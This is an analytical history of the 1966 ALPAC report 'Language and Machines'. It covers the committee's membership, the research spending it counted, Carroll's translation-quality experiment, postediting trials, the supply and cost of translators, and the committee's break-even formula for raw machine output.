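# The 1966 ALPAC report "Language and Machines": findings and recommendations

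## The committee and the question it was asked

The National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966) is a report on whether the United States government should keep paying for machine translation, or translation by computer. A small panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), wrote it for the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which had funded such work for about a decade. ALPAC found no shortage of human translators. It judged machine output worse than human work and seldom worth its cost, and it saw no predictable prospect of useful machine translation. It recommended funding computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, and tools to help human translators. In the retrospective *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) credits the report with ending substantial American funding of machine translation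 research for about twenty years.

### Machine translation before the committee

On 7 January 1954 IBM and Georgetown University showed reporters a computer program that turned Russian sentences into English. An operator who knew no Russian typed the sentences in, and a printer produced the English almost at once. Plumb (1954), in *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, reported on the front page of the New York Times that the system had only 250 words so far, but there was no foreseeable limit to how many it could store.

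*The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins 2004) explains that the program was simpler than the headlines suggested. The 250 "words" were stems and endings, each stored with at most two English equivalents and a few code numbers. A code on one entry made the computer check the codes of its neighbor, and the computer then used six rules to choose which equivalent to print and whether to swap the two items. The Russian stem *ugl-* had the equivalents "coal" and "angle", and the computer printed "angle" if the ending *-a* followed and "coal" if the ending was *-ya*. The rules used only adjacent items. Most of the sixty-odd sentences concerned organic chemistry, and none was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. The team had written dictionary entries to fit the sentences on other subjects, which were the ones journalists liked best. Hutchins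 calls the demonstration a showcase for attracting funds.

Léon Dostert, who ran the Georgetown side, predicted working translation in important areas of several languages within five years, perhaps three. He and his colleague Paul Garvin told the press they had chosen Russian because it was difficult, so a system that could translate it could handle any language. According to Hutchins, the choice was also political, because Washington was already worried about how little it knew about events in the Soviet Union. Even so, Georgetown received no official funding until June 1956, and by then a Soviet institute had built a similar prototype. Within months of starting full-scale work, the Georgetown group abandoned its 1954 coding scheme.

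The Ballistic Research Laboratories (1958) reported that by January 1958 the NSF could identify a dozen organizations working on machine translation. It surveyed them and found that they worked mainly on Russian scientific text. Two years later, the House Committee on Science and Astronautics, in *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), compared the NSF and CIA programs with research abroad, especially in the Soviet Union.

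By the early 1960s a few systems could process whole documents. Readers got either raw output, just as the computer printed it, or postedited output, which a person had corrected, usually with the Russian original at hand. Raw output sometimes left Russian words untranslated or gave three or four English alternatives for a single word.

Much of what follows uses two government services as examples of machine and human translation. The Air Force's Foreign Technology Division (FTD), at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, ran a postedited Russian-to-English machine translation service on IBM equipment. It became fully operational in February 1964 and supplied its translations free within certain areas. The Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS), an office of the Commerce Department, sold human translations to the rest of the government. A group of federal agencies had set it up in 1957.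 Its small staff sent the work out to chemists, physicists, economists and other specialists who knew a foreign language and translated part time at home.

### Members and witnesses

The three sponsoring agencies had formed a joint group to coordinate their programs, and the group wanted independent technical advice. In October 1963 Leland Haworth, director of the NSF, asked the National Academy of Sciences on the agencies' behalf to create a committee. The committee first met in April 1964 under John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories.

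No member of the committee was an active machine translation researcher. Two members, David Hays of the RAND Corporation and Anthony Oettinger of Harvard, had worked in the field, but Hutchins writes that both had stopped by the time the committee met, disillusioned with recent progress. John Carroll of Harvard was a psychologist, and Alan Perlis of the Carnegie Institute of Technology was a researcher in artificial intelligence. The linguists were Charles Hockett of Cornell, who resigned in December 1964, and Eric Hamp of Chicago, who joined in February 1965, after three of the four rounds of hearings.

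Appendix 20 of the National Academy of Sciences report lists seventeen witnesses. The largest group from the translation trade came in the autumn of 1964 and included a freelance translator, the president of the American Translators Association, and Thomas Miller, the director of JPRS. Most of the MT researchers came in March 1965. They included Garvin, by then at the Bunker-Ramo Corporation; Gilbert King of Itek, who had developed the FTD system while at IBM; and Winfred Lehmann of the University of Texas. No one from FTD is on the list. The committee drew its information about FTD's operations from a study by the consulting firm Arthur D. Little, two of whose staff had appeared in December.

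Georgetown is also missing from the list. R. Ross Macdonald, who directed the university's MT project, complained after publication that the committee had never discussed machine translation with the project's members. He also thought it should have looked harder at places that were using machine translation, such as the Oak Ridge National Laboratory and Euratom, the European atomic energy body. The complaint is a strong one, because Georgetown is the report's first example of failure and had received more government money than any other recipient the report identifies. The committee did print a sample from the Georgetown system installed at Euratom's laboratory in Italy. It also heard Garvin, who had worked at Georgetown until 1960, but he had left to pursue a method that the project did not adopt and could hardly speak for it.

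Pierce had a draft ready on 4 May 1965, less than seven weeks after the last hearing. The draft, the National Academy of Sciences' *Report of NAS-NRC Committee on Automatic Language Processing* (1965), already contains the main conclusions of the published report, many of them word for word, with a blank where Pierce meant to put recent specimens of machine output. It also declined to agree with a commentator who had called the earliest MT workers "charlatans and crooks", in a sentence that was left out of the published report.

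The letter of transmittal to Frederick Seitz, president of the National Academy of Sciences, is dated 20 August 1965. The Academy's Committee on Science and Public Policy reviewed the text on 13 March 1966, and a letter of 27 July added a statement from Pierce on funding for linguistics. The Academy first printed the report in November 1966, fifteen months after the letter of transmittal, and reprinted it twice in 1967. The machine output it discussed dated mostly from 1964 and early 1965.

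The report has 34 pages of text and about 90 pages of appendices. Hutchins counts only one six-page chapter and four appendices that deal directly with machine translation.

### The $20 million

ALPAC estimated that the government had spent "some $20 million" over ten years on machine translation and closely related subjects. Appendix 16 gives the breakdown.

| Source of funds | Amount |
|---|---|
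| Air Force | $9,613,000 |
| Army | $1,322,000 |
| Navy | $971,600 |
| *Department of Defense, subtotal* | *$11,906,600* |
| National Science Foundation | $6,585,227 |
| Central Intelligence Agency | $1,314,869 |
| **Total** | **$19,806,696** |

The figure is less precise than its last digits suggest. Pierce's draft had put it at $15 million. The committee let each sponsor decide what counted as MT research, and it acknowledged that including more or less related work could produce a different estimate.

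Hutchins argues that American research on machine translation proper received closer to $12–13 million. Some of the deductions from the total are easy to check: $1,362,200 for Zellig Harris's group at the University of Pennsylvania, whose work even contemporaries saw as having no direct connection with MT; $101,250 for a research unit in Cambridge, England; $59,000 for ALPAC itself; and $35,033 for conferences. These add up to just under $1.6 million, and subtracting them lowers the total only to about $18.2 million.

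Nearly all the rest of the gap depends on Air Force funding, which the appendix lists by year without naming recipients. Hutchins thinks perhaps as much as two thirds of this money went into computer equipment. That would be $6.4 million, leaving about $11.8 million for research. For the research total to fall between $12 million and $13 million, the equipment share has to be between roughly 55 and 65 percent. That is plausible, but the lower figure then depends on an estimate about one sponsor's grants and doesn't call most of the committee's accounting into question. The committee also slightly undercounted, because neither the CIA's total nor the NSF's includes $325,000 that the CIA passed through the NSF to Georgetown and ALPAC.

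The committee compared its figure for research spending with the cost of a year of government translation, which it put at about $13 million, and found that the research had cost more. The two costs are about equal if Hutchins's figure is used instead. Hutchins still considers the amount large and thinks ALPAC was right to stress the poor return on it.

### Two grounds for funding

In the preface to the National Academy of Sciences report, the committee allowed two grounds on which an agency could justify supporting research in automatic language processing. The first was that the field was intellectually challenging and broadly relevant to the agency's mission. The second, which was practical and much stricter, required the work to show "a clear promise of effecting early cost reductions", of substantially improving performance, or of meeting an operational need.

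ALPAC judged machine translation on the second ground, because the practical aim had motivated much of the support. It said this was clear and gave no further argument, but the spending record supports it fairly well. Defense and the CIA supplied two thirds of the money, and the NSF's share came from its Office of Science Information Services, whose job, as its name suggests, was to get scientific literature to the people who needed it.

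The choice determined how the committee read its evidence. Victor Yngve, who headed the machine translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to Pierce that fully automatic translation would some day be feasible and economical, but that it required basic knowledge nobody yet had, and no one could say how soon that knowledge would come. This is a respectable case for a research grant on the first ground, but it nearly rules out support on the second, because no one could promise an early gain. ALPAC thought it wise to continue the research "in the name of science", so long as nobody expected it to improve practical translation. The committee added that its attitude might have been different if there had been a pressing need for machine translation.

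Much therefore depended on whether the existing supply of translation was adequate. Pierce's draft opened with the state of machine translation and then turned to supply and demand. The published version reverses the order, with eighteen pages on human translators, their numbers and their prices before it discusses the machines. This made human translation, which the government could already buy, the standard that machine translation had to beat.

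The practical test also limited the committee's attention to Russian documents and American government readers. Hutchins faults the committee for this, and for overlooking the needs of commerce and industry. The committee was at least partly responsible for the narrow focus. Its sponsors were arguably entitled to ask only about their own needs, but Pierce's letter of transmittal describes the assignment as advice on "the general field of mechanical translation of foreign languages".

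The first ground also remained. The committee called the effect on linguistics by far the most important outcome of machine translation (MT) work, and it recommended that the government support linguistics as a science. An MT researcher could fairly object that the committee charged the whole cost to MT but credited the main benefit to linguistics.

The committee's definition of machine translation also affected its findings. The committee wrote that the term "presumably means" going by algorithm from machine-readable source text to useful target text, with no human translation or editing. (Machine-readable text in 1966 was mostly text that a typist had punched onto cards or paper tape.) People corrected FTD's daily output, so the committee classed the service as human-aided machine translation. Georgetown did not meet the definition either, because when it tried to produce useful output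 in 1962, "after 8 years of work", it had to resort to postediting. The eight years run from the 1954 demonstration, and six had passed since the first grant.

By this definition, ALPAC could state flatly that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text. The claim depends on the word "useful", since raw output existed in quantity. A small group of scientists at Oak Ridge read it regularly and were satisfied with it, but the committee found it mostly decipherable, slow and painful to read, and sometimes misleading or wrong. Carroll designed an experiment to measure how far it fell short of human translation.

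## How well machines translated

### Carroll's experiment

Before Carroll, Pfafflin (1965) had measured the quality of machine translation at Pierce's Bell Telephone Laboratories. In *Evaluation of Machine Translations by Reading Comprehension Tests and Subjective Judgments*, Pfafflin tested how well people understood passages from a Russian electrical engineering journal, some translated by an IBM machine and some by a human. Carroll (1966), in *An Experiment in Evaluating the Quality of Translations*, objected that this method needs a new test for every translation, and that the tests may differ in difficulty. He wanted a fixed scale that would suit any scientific text.

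The sponsoring agencies had obtained several translations of one Russian book, *Mashina i Mysl'* ("Machine and Thought", Moscow, 1960), six of which were complete. Humans had made three of the six, a supposedly careful published translation and two quick ones by different translators. The other three came from computer programs that Carroll calls only A, B and C. He drew 36 sentences at random from each of four passages, on subjects such as logic and the origin of cybernetics, for a total of 144 sentences, each in six versions.

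Two groups of 18 men rated the translated sentences. One group were Harvard science students with high verbal test scores and no Russian. The other group read Russian well, and most of them taught it or were graduate students in it. Each rater saw only one of the six versions of a given sentence, so that a clear version could not help him understand a muddled one. The raters saw the sentences one at a time, in random order. They knew that machines had produced some of the translations, but not which ones.

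A rater first read the translated sentence, timing himself with a stopwatch, and scored its intelligibility from 1 (hopelessly unintelligible) to 9 (reads like ordinary text). A 5 means that "the general idea is intelligible only after considerable study", though the reader then feels fairly confident of it. Carroll had made the scale by sorting about 200 sentences into nine piles that seemed to him evenly spaced in intelligibility and then describing each pile.

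Carroll measured a translation's fidelity by how much the original added to it. Raters read the translation, then the original, and scored the added information from 0 to 9, a measure Carroll called informativeness. A score of 0 means the original added nothing because the translation had already conveyed the meaning, while a 9 means the original reversed what the rater had understood, so the translation had failed. The scale covers both omissions and distortions, and people who know no Russian can use it. In place of the original, the students read a new English version by two members of Harvard's Slavic department. Carroll had meant to use the published translation, but when he compared it with the Russian, he found a number of questionable and possibly misleading passages.

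The National Academy of Sciences report, which printed a summary of the experiment as Appendix 10, gives the students' average scores for intelligibility.

| Translation | Mean intelligibility |
|---|---|
| Human, published | 8.30 |
| Human, quick | 8.21 |
| Human, quick (another translator) | 7.36 |
| Machine, program B | 5.72 |
| Machine, program A | 5.50 |
| Machine, program C | 4.73 |

Every human translation scored higher than every machine translation, by margins too large to be due to chance. The published translation was not reliably better than the first of the quick human translations. Machine-translated sentences took about twice as long to read and rate as human-translated ones. The students needed 6 to 8 seconds for the human versions of one question, about what degree of automation makes a mechanism an automaton, and 11 to 25 seconds for the machine versions.

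Average informativeness fell almost exactly as average intelligibility rose, so the clearer translations were also more faithful. The students' fidelity scores depended on the quality of the stand-in for the Russian original, which Carroll did not test. But the raters who knew Russian used the original itself, and they also rated all three human translations above the machine translations.

Human and machine scores overlapped considerably despite the difference in averages, and some machine sentences scored higher than some human ones. In one of Carroll's examples, the machine translation conveyed the meaning better than the published one. The Russian sentence says that by no means every machine may be called an automaton. The published version, "each machine is far from being called an automaton", scored 8.33 for intelligibility, but the students then gave the original 5.67 for informativeness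 because it told them something different. Program A's clumsier "by far not every machine is called automatic machine" scored 7.00 for intelligibility, but the original then scored only 2.00 for informativeness because the translation had already conveyed more of its meaning.

The experiment showed that the machine sentences were harder to understand and less faithful. It is weaker evidence about how well a scientist could use a whole machine-translated article, because a reader can often work out a bad sentence from the surrounding text and knowledge of the field. Carroll also excluded sentences that a translator had skipped or cut short through obvious carelessness, because he thought good management could prevent this. That was reasonable for a study of method, but it meant that these omissions didn't lower the translators' scores, even though they would have affected readers.

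### How much readers understood

The committee also had results from a test that used whole documents. D. B. Orr and V. H. Small of the American Institutes for Research tested readers on the same Russian documents in human translation, in FTD's postedited translation, and in the raw output of FTD's machine. Their preliminary report came out in June 1965, and the ALPAC report gives their results as losses relative to human translation.

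| Text | Accuracy | Speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw | −10% | −21% | −29% |
| Physics, postedited | −3% | −11% | −13% |
| Earth sciences, raw | −16% | −21% | −25% |
| Earth sciences, postedited | −5% | −11% | −23% |

The committee did not explain how accuracy differed from comprehension, or why postediting improved comprehension so little in the earth sciences. Still, the table supports its view that raw output slowed readers and reduced their understanding, and that postediting only partly made up for this.

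Orr and Small's readers were 21 percent slower with machine translations, while Carroll's raters took twice as long. Part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Carroll's raters had to work out isolated sentences and choose a score while being timed, whereas Orr and Small's readers had a document in front of them. Orr and Small's task is closer to what a government analyst does, but the committee used Carroll's doubling in its cost formula.

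### The samples and the errors in them

The committee printed recent output from four systems, all from November 1964 or later, so that readers could judge it for themselves. The systems had all translated the same Russian article on space biology, and each failed in different ways.

Bunker-Ramo's program printed alternative translations and left the choice to the reader. It described short orbital flights as "safe/not dangerous/secure" and listed "onion/bow" among the plants on board. The program from the company Computer Concepts left many words in Russian, including the most important one in the opening sentence, which said the flights "are BEZOPASNYMI" (safe). The Georgetown system at Euratom translated the Russian for guinea pigs as "the maritime piglets". FTD's output was the easiest of the four to follow, but it contained some mistakes without any sign that they were wrong, such as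 "gray-fineness in blood" for serotonin and "cages of different fabrics" for cells of different tissues.

Some of these faults would have been harder to fix than others. An untranslated word needs a dictionary entry, which is tedious but straightforward to write. To choose between "onion" and "bow" as a translation, the program has to use the context, and ten years of work had not produced a general way of doing that.

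After the samples, the report listed sentences from the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration, such as "TNT is produced from coal", and remarked that these were more readable than the later samples. Hutchins considers this comparison perhaps a major flaw in the committee's method. The 1964 systems were translating unfamiliar text whose vocabulary could not be added to their dictionaries beforehand, whereas the 1954 program was built to produce a restricted set of sentences. The committee also did not tell readers that the Bunker-Ramo and Computer Concepts systems were experimental prototypes.

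The objection is right if anyone takes the comparison to show that machine translation had failed to improve or had got worse. The committee's stated point was narrower. It acknowledged that the old sentences were "simple, or selected, text" and called such results deceptively encouraging. That is a fair warning about demonstrations, and it fits what Hutchins found about the 1954 one. But a reader who sees good English from 1954 printed under bad English from 1964 will probably draw the broader conclusion.

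Appendix 11 of the National Academy of Sciences report gives two counts of errors, both based on posteditors' corrections. In one, IBM's Watson Research Center examined four translated articles and found about 14, 19, 19 and 36 corrections per 100 words. In three of the articles, the largest group of corrections involved words with several meanings. In the fourth, which had the most corrections, four fifths were miscellaneous.

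In its study of FTD, Arthur D. Little sorted 7,573 corrections to the machine's output. Missing words made up 35 percent, wrong words 26 percent, word order 13 percent, and choices between printed alternatives 12 percent. More than half of the missing words were articles, which Russian does not have and an English reader can usually do without. In about 30 percent of the cases where the editor had to deal with a pair of alternatives, both were wrong. The counts show how much work a posteditor had to do, but they are a poor measure of how badly a reader would be misled, because a missing "the" and a mistranslation like "gray-fineness" each count as one correction.

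### Whether correcting was quicker than translating

FTD's readers normally got corrected text, so the trial in Appendix 14 tested whether correcting machine output took less work than translating from scratch. Twenty-three people timed themselves translating a 1,135-word excerpt from *Machine and Thought* and correcting a machine translation of a different 765-word excerpt. Eleven worked under contract for JPRS, six were government translators, three came from commercial agencies and three taught Russian at the Defense Language Institute.

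The translators averaged 8.7 words a minute both when translating and when postediting machine output. The four fastest translators produced 34 percent less when postediting, while the four slowest produced 37 percent more. Because the sample was small, the committee concluded only tentatively that postediting would probably waste an adept translator's skills and was likely to help a slow one.

Some of that pattern would have appeared even if postediting had no such effect. The committee identified the fast and slow translators from a single timed passage, and people who do unusually well or badly once tend to score closer to the average the next time. This probably doesn't fully explain the drop for the four fastest, from 16.3 to 10.4 words a minute, because it is so steep. Everyone also translated the same excerpt and postedited the same second one, so if one excerpt was harder, the comparison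 of the two tasks is off by an unknown amount.

The equal averages also slightly understate the benefit of postediting, because an average of speeds gives extra weight to fast workers, whom postediting slowed down. Total times calculated from the listed speeds show that the group needed about 5 percent less time per word to postedit than to translate. That saving is too small to justify machine translation, especially since someone had to punch the Russian text onto cards first.

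Of the 23 translators, eight found postediting harder than translating, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one put it between easier and the same. Most thought it tedious, though several said the output helped them with technical terms. Only one seldom had to look at the Russian, which casts serious doubt on whether editors who didn't know Russian could do the job.

Hutchins complains that the committee took an inconclusive study and stressed its negative side in the main text, quoting at length a translator, R. T. Beyer, who had spent at least as much time editing as he would have spent translating. The complaint is about half right. The committee gave Beyer a long paragraph and no space to the divided opinions, but it added a few lines later that FTD's staff, by FTD's own figures, postedited faster than they translated.

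### The editors' ranking

The committee then took five finished translations from JPRS and five from FTD, removed the identifying marks, and asked seven judges to rank the ten by how well they read. One judge owned a translation agency, and the other six edited scientific writing for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. With 100 points for a first place, 90 for a second and so on, the JPRS translations received 2,350 points in total and the FTD translations 1,500.

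This is the weakest of the committee's tests. The two services had not translated the same texts. The JPRS items covered subjects such as Soviet agriculture and brucellosis prevention, while the FTD items covered subjects such as shock waves and ruby lasers, so an editor's preference could reflect the topic or the Russian author's prose. The editors also judged only the English, so the test did not measure accuracy.

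One of the five FTD items was an unedited rough draft by a human translator, not a machine translation. The committee had included it deliberately, and six of the seven judges ranked it last. Without it, JPRS translations still rank modestly higher, with an average place of 4.3 out of nine, compared with 5.9 for postedited machine translations.

The JPRS translations' lead could also be due to chance. If each JPRS item is paired with each FTD item, including the rough draft, the JPRS item scores higher in 20 of the 25 pairs and ties in one. That is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level by the Mann-Whitney test, a standard test for comparing two groups of scores. The committee admitted that the sample was too small for much confidence and concluded in the appendix that the JPRS translations were "somewhat better", but in the main text it called them simply "superior".

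### Old evidence and satisfied readers

In January 1967, two months after publication, a group of government research administrators met in Washington to discuss the harm the report had done. They said that FTD had kept improving its system since 1964 and that the committee had ignored newer information. Titus reported their objections that March in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*, and added that the report's basic weakness was its reliance on data that were probably two years old.

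Titus gives 6 November 1964 as the date of the latest FTD material, but in the editors' test that is the date on the JPRS translations. The newest FTD machine translation is a month older, and the other three have serial numbers from 1963, before the service was fully operational. The newest was also the best of the four. It ranked fourth of the ten translations, close behind the three leading JPRS items, and one editor ranked it first. A single document proves very little, but this result is consistent with what the administrators said. To make their case, they needed a new test of FTD's 1966 output, and Titus does not mention one.

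Another objection concerned people who chose to read raw output. As far as the committee could determine, two attempts had been made to give analysts unedited translations, and neither was satisfactory. Arthur D. Little reported that readers at FTD had generally disliked them. But the scientists at Oak Ridge, who received raw output from the Georgetown system (about 200,000 words a year, by Titus's account), were satisfied and liked the speed.

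Oak Ridge's readers were in a different position from Carroll's students. Jordan, Brown and Hutton explain in *Computerized Russian Translation at ORNL* (1977) that Oak Ridge translated only what a user had requested and would pay for. Its readers therefore wanted a particular paper, usually knew the subject, and could weigh the awkward English against a wait of days or weeks. François Kertesz, who did most to keep the service running, had argued in a letter of August 1964 that "only the actual user who needs the information can evaluate" such a translation, which would rule out Carroll's students, however clever they were.

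Bozena Dostert's 1973 survey had 58 respondents, who had read the Georgetown system's translations at Oak Ridge and in Europe. According to a summary by Jordan and colleagues, 92.4 percent of the ratings were "good" or "acceptable", and 87 percent of respondents preferred a machine translation to a human one that took three times as long. Almost all had recommended the service to colleagues or would do so. Familiarity with the subject mattered most for understanding the text, and users thought better vocabulary more important than better syntax.

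The survey is good evidence that raw output could be useful to specialists, which the committee had come close to denying. It is not a reliable guide to how many specialists would want it, because people who had tried the service and given up were unlikely to be among the respondents. The rating scale was also generous. According to Van Slype (1979), users could choose only between good, acceptable and poor, so a text that was hard to read could still count as a success.

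It is also somewhat unclear how much the text had been edited. Jordan and colleagues write that users who knew the subject needed no postediting, but Gerrard (1976), who ran Oak Ridge's language services, recalled that the laboratory's earlier work "was usually post-edited". Gerrard did not expect human editing to become unnecessary in the immediate future.

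## Whether more translation was needed, and what it cost

An awkward translation is still better than none, so ALPAC tried to find out whether American readers were going without translations they needed, and whether machines could supply them more cheaply than people.

### Demand

English-speaking scientists needed less translation than most other scientists because so much of the literature was already in English. *Language and Machines* cites a survey by the translator R. T. Beyer. Of 3,000 papers listed in *Physics Abstracts*, 76 percent were in English and 14 percent in Russian. In a sample of 350 from the Soviet *Referativny Zhurnal*, 63 percent were in English and 24 percent in Russian. The committee acknowledged that the proportions varied by field.

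The committee also thought that heavy users of Russian translations might do better to learn the language. It wrote that a scientist could learn to read Russian papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. Pierce's draft for the National Academy of Sciences gives supporting figures from three studies, which were 72 hours, 45 to 60 hours, and 45 to 200 hours. The third study found that one scientist might need four times as much teaching as another. These are hours of tuition, a detail missing from the published version. The Defense Language Institute's ten-week course in scientific Russian took 300 hours, though it also taught some conversation. Government agencies had sent few people to such courses.

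ALPAC estimated that the government spent $13.07 million a year on translation. In-house translators accounted for $5.3 million and commercial agencies for $3.6 million. JPRS, the NSF's journal program and translations made abroad accounted for nearly all the rest. The committee acknowledged that the estimate was rough. It combined figures from three fiscal years, and the entry for FTD's machine translation, $270,000 for seven months, is hard to reconcile with the price of $36 per 1,000 words that the committee gives elsewhere. At that price, FTD's reported output from June through September 1964 alone would have cost more than $300,000.

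The national total, including the private sector, was about $22 million, although this may count the government's purchases from commercial agencies twice. Either way, translation was a small business, and the committee said it was puzzled that anyone would spend heavily to mechanize "a small and already economically depressed industry".

### Supply

The committee's evidence that translators were plentiful came mainly from the US Employment Service in Washington and JPRS. The Employment Service had 523 translators on its register and, when the committee wrote, no requests for a full-time one. JPRS had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee said JPRS could double its output immediately and handle two and a half times the demand at the time for Chinese translation.

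There was also evidence of a shortage. Forty-five information facilities, most of them in the government, had told a House committee that a lack of translators limited their work. Pierce dismissed them in a footnote to his draft, asking why they did not use the employment service. But for the published report, ALPAC wrote to all 45 to ask whether they lacked qualified translators or authorized positions.

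Twenty-five replied. Nine clearly said that a lack of translators had limited them, and seven of these blamed a lack of positions. Only one, a research center outside the government, blamed a lack of qualified people. Six said they had not been limited, and most of the others either did no translation or had too few requests to justify a permanent post. The committee concluded that any shortage was a shortage of positions, which made it a budget problem and not a reason to fund machine translation research.

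That conclusion fits the replies, but 20 of the facilities that had complained did not answer. Readers also still have to wait for documents when an agency lacks the budget to hire a translator. The committee's argument works if agencies that could not hire translators could still buy translations from JPRS, but the report doesn't say whether they had the money.

Titus argued that the committee had misread the Washington register. Some of the 523 people listed were freelancers who could not take full-time jobs, some were immigrants on visitors' visas, and others were bilingual but had not been tested on technical documents. The employment service had made a special effort to find translators that year, and without it the register had since shrunk to a couple of dozen names. The administrators who met in January 1967 denied there was any surplus of translators. They described an Air Force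 division that advertised nationwide for two, found none, and eventually lost the positions.

Two unfilled jobs prove little, but the criticism of the register is convincing, and some of the committee's own data support it. Appendix 8 lists between two and five openings a month outside Washington in 1964, repeatedly in New Jersey and Missouri. The Labor Department explained that employers had difficulty finding qualified people, but the committee printed this explanation only in the appendix and left it out of the main text. Pay may have been part of the problem. Federal translators earned about $6,850 a year on average, while the median for government scientists was $9,000. The committee noted that a technically trained person who knew two languages would do better as a scientist. There could therefore have been a surplus of translators overall and a shortage of good technical ones.

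The JPRS figures are stronger evidence, because JPRS was already hiring these translators and selling their work. But only 35 percent of its output in fiscal 1964 was scientific or technical, and the committee did not say how many of the idle contractors could translate Russian physics.

For intelligence work, where needs were harder to judge, the committee relied on what the agencies asked for. No intelligence organization it had met wanted more money for human translation, which the committee considered "decisive." It had also heard that analysts could not keep up with what they already received. Some of the same agencies wanted more money for machine translation, which the committee found ironic. These agencies may have wanted more translation than they could afford at the price of human translation.

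A US Air Force (1976) working group found a shortfall of between 5 and 12 million words of Russian, mostly writing on military doctrine and related subjects, not science. The agencies differed, however. The Army estimated that its translators could produce 17.5 million words of Russian a year and had needed only 6.8 million, and the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, which represented the CIA in the group, said it had enough people. These findings mildly support ALPAC's view of scientific translation, though they come ten years later.

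The committee's finding covered only translation into English, and the situation was different elsewhere. At Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which had its own machine translation project, Szanser (1966) wrote that neither private translators nor cover-to-cover translations of journals could cope with the volume of foreign technical literature, especially Russian. Hutchins faults ALPAC for ignoring commerce and other languages, and argues that this neglect reinforced an insularity that set back American work on multilingual systems while Europe and Japan made progress. The criticism shows that "no shortage" was too narrow a finding to settle whether machine translation was worth developing, though it does not show that Washington was short of Russian translators.

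### Too much translation

ALPAC was more worried that the government was translating papers nobody wanted. Its main evidence was a 1962 study in which American journals refereed translated Soviet articles as if they were new submissions.

| Soviet journal | Articles | Acceptable to the American counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Sechenov Physiological Journal | 36 | 31% |
| Biophysics | 41 | 23% |
| Problems of Oncology | 25 | 76% |

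The referees thought that eight more of the biophysics papers belonged in some other American journal, which would raise that figure to a little over 40 percent. Each result comes from only two issues of a journal. The committee also gave no acceptance rate for American submissions, so readers can't tell whether 31 percent is low. An unpublishable paper can still be worth reading, particularly for an analyst who tracks what Soviet laboratories are doing.

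The evidence from readers is better. A survey of American chemists found that their biggest complaint about translations was delay, not quality. Twice as many preferred translations of individual articles as needed as preferred cover-to-cover translations of journals. A Defense Department research organization similarly told the committee that routine translation covered many articles that did not deserve it, while special requests took too long.

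The committee concluded that agencies should translate only what someone had requested, except for journals and books that were reasonably sure to have paying readers. It preferred JPRS's practice of charging for translations to FTD's free service, because free translations encouraged waste. For the same reason, it dismissed the demand for one free program, which had translations made in Israel, Poland and Yugoslavia, even though that demand was five times what the program could supply.

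### Delivery times

If readers mainly wanted requested articles quickly, FTD served them badly. Its postedited machine translations took an average of 109 days, or 44 for high-priority documents. JPRS guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days and 100 pages in 30. An average FTD document had about 8,000 Russian words, or 10,800 in English, and would probably have fit within the 50 pages that JPRS guaranteed in 15 days.

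The comparison is a little unfair because it sets FTD's measured average against JPRS's stated policy. FTD's human contractors were also slow, usually taking 65 days plus 1.3 days per 1,000 Russian words, or about 75 days for an average document.

Very little of the delay came from the computer, which translated about 7,500 words an hour and could finish an average document in just over an hour. The rest of the 109 days went on postediting, production, and waiting between steps. The figure therefore shows that FTD's service was slow, but it is a poor guide to how quickly a reader could have had raw output. François Kertesz of Oak Ridge told Nelson (1967), who covered the report for *Science*, that 16 to 20 scientists there had regularly used unedited machine translation over the previous two years. He said it was no cheaper there than human translation but much quicker.

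### Prices

Raw machine translation was by far the cheapest, and postedited machine translation cost about 10 percent less than the work of FTD's own translators. The table lists the committee's prices on the same basis.

| Type of translation | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Raw machine output | $7.63 | Excluded |
| JPRS | $21.60 | Included |
| FTD, outside contractors | $33 | Contractor's included |
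| FTD, postedited machine translation | $36 | Excluded |
| FTD, in-house translators | $40 | Excluded |

JPRS charged $16 per 1,000 words of English. In Appendix 9, *Cost Estimates of Various Types of Translation*, the committee converted this to $21.60, because 1,000 words of Russian become about 1,350 in English. Elsewhere it left out the conversion. Appendix 5 states that JPRS could do FTD's work "for less than half the price", which is true if $16 is compared with FTD's $36, but the converted price of $21.60 is 60 percent of $36. The claim may still have been correct, because FTD's figure omitted overhead and the cost of its equipment. If these added more than 20 percent, JPRS did cost less than half as much.

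Most of FTD's cost was for human work. Postediting made up 31 percent, and recomposition, which meant preparing the final pages with their figures and equations, made up 40 percent. Typing the Russian into the machine made up only 11 percent, so the committee reasoned that a device that read printed Russian automatically would save little.

The committee also estimated the staff needed by a hypothetical agency that used 50,000 words of Russian a day. Postedited machine translation would take 22 people, 14 of whom had to know Russian, while ordinary translation would take 25 translators. The committee concluded that the agency "might as well hire a few more translators". This argument depends on the committee's finding about the supply of translators, because if good ones were scarce, needing 14 people who knew Russian instead of 25 would be a real advantage.

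The committee thought it better still for the agency's 50 analysts to read Russian themselves. Translations for them would cost between $240,000 a year from JPRS and $440,000 from in-house staff, while the committee put the cost for analysts who knew Russian at zero. Including training would not have changed the result much, since sending all 50 on the ten-week course would have had a one-time cost of about $154,000 in salaries and benefits, by the committee's pay figures. But newly trained analysts would read Russian more slowly than English. At the committee's rate of $10 an hour, each extra hour a day per analyst would cost the agency $110,000 a year, so a little over two extra hours would cancel the savings from not paying JPRS. ALPAC left this cost out for people learning Russian, though it counted readers' time in full as a cost of raw machine translation.

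### The break-even formula

Raw output was cheap to produce but slow to read, so its real cost depended on the number of readers. The committee expressed this in a formula for the money saved by using it:

S = CH − CM − WN(TM − TH)

S is the saving per 1,000 words. CH is the cost of human translation, $21.60 from JPRS, and CM is the cost of raw machine translation, $7.63. W is the cost of a reader's time, $10 an hour including benefits, and N is the number of readers. TM and TH are the hours needed to read 1,000 words of machine and human translation. The committee used 0.08 hours for human translation, based on a reading speed of 200 words a minute. It doubled this to 0.16 for machine translation because Carroll's raters had taken twice as long.

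The machine therefore saves $13.97 in production, but each reader loses time worth 80 cents. The net saving is $13.17 with one reader and 37 cents with 17, but with 18 readers there is a net loss of 43 cents.

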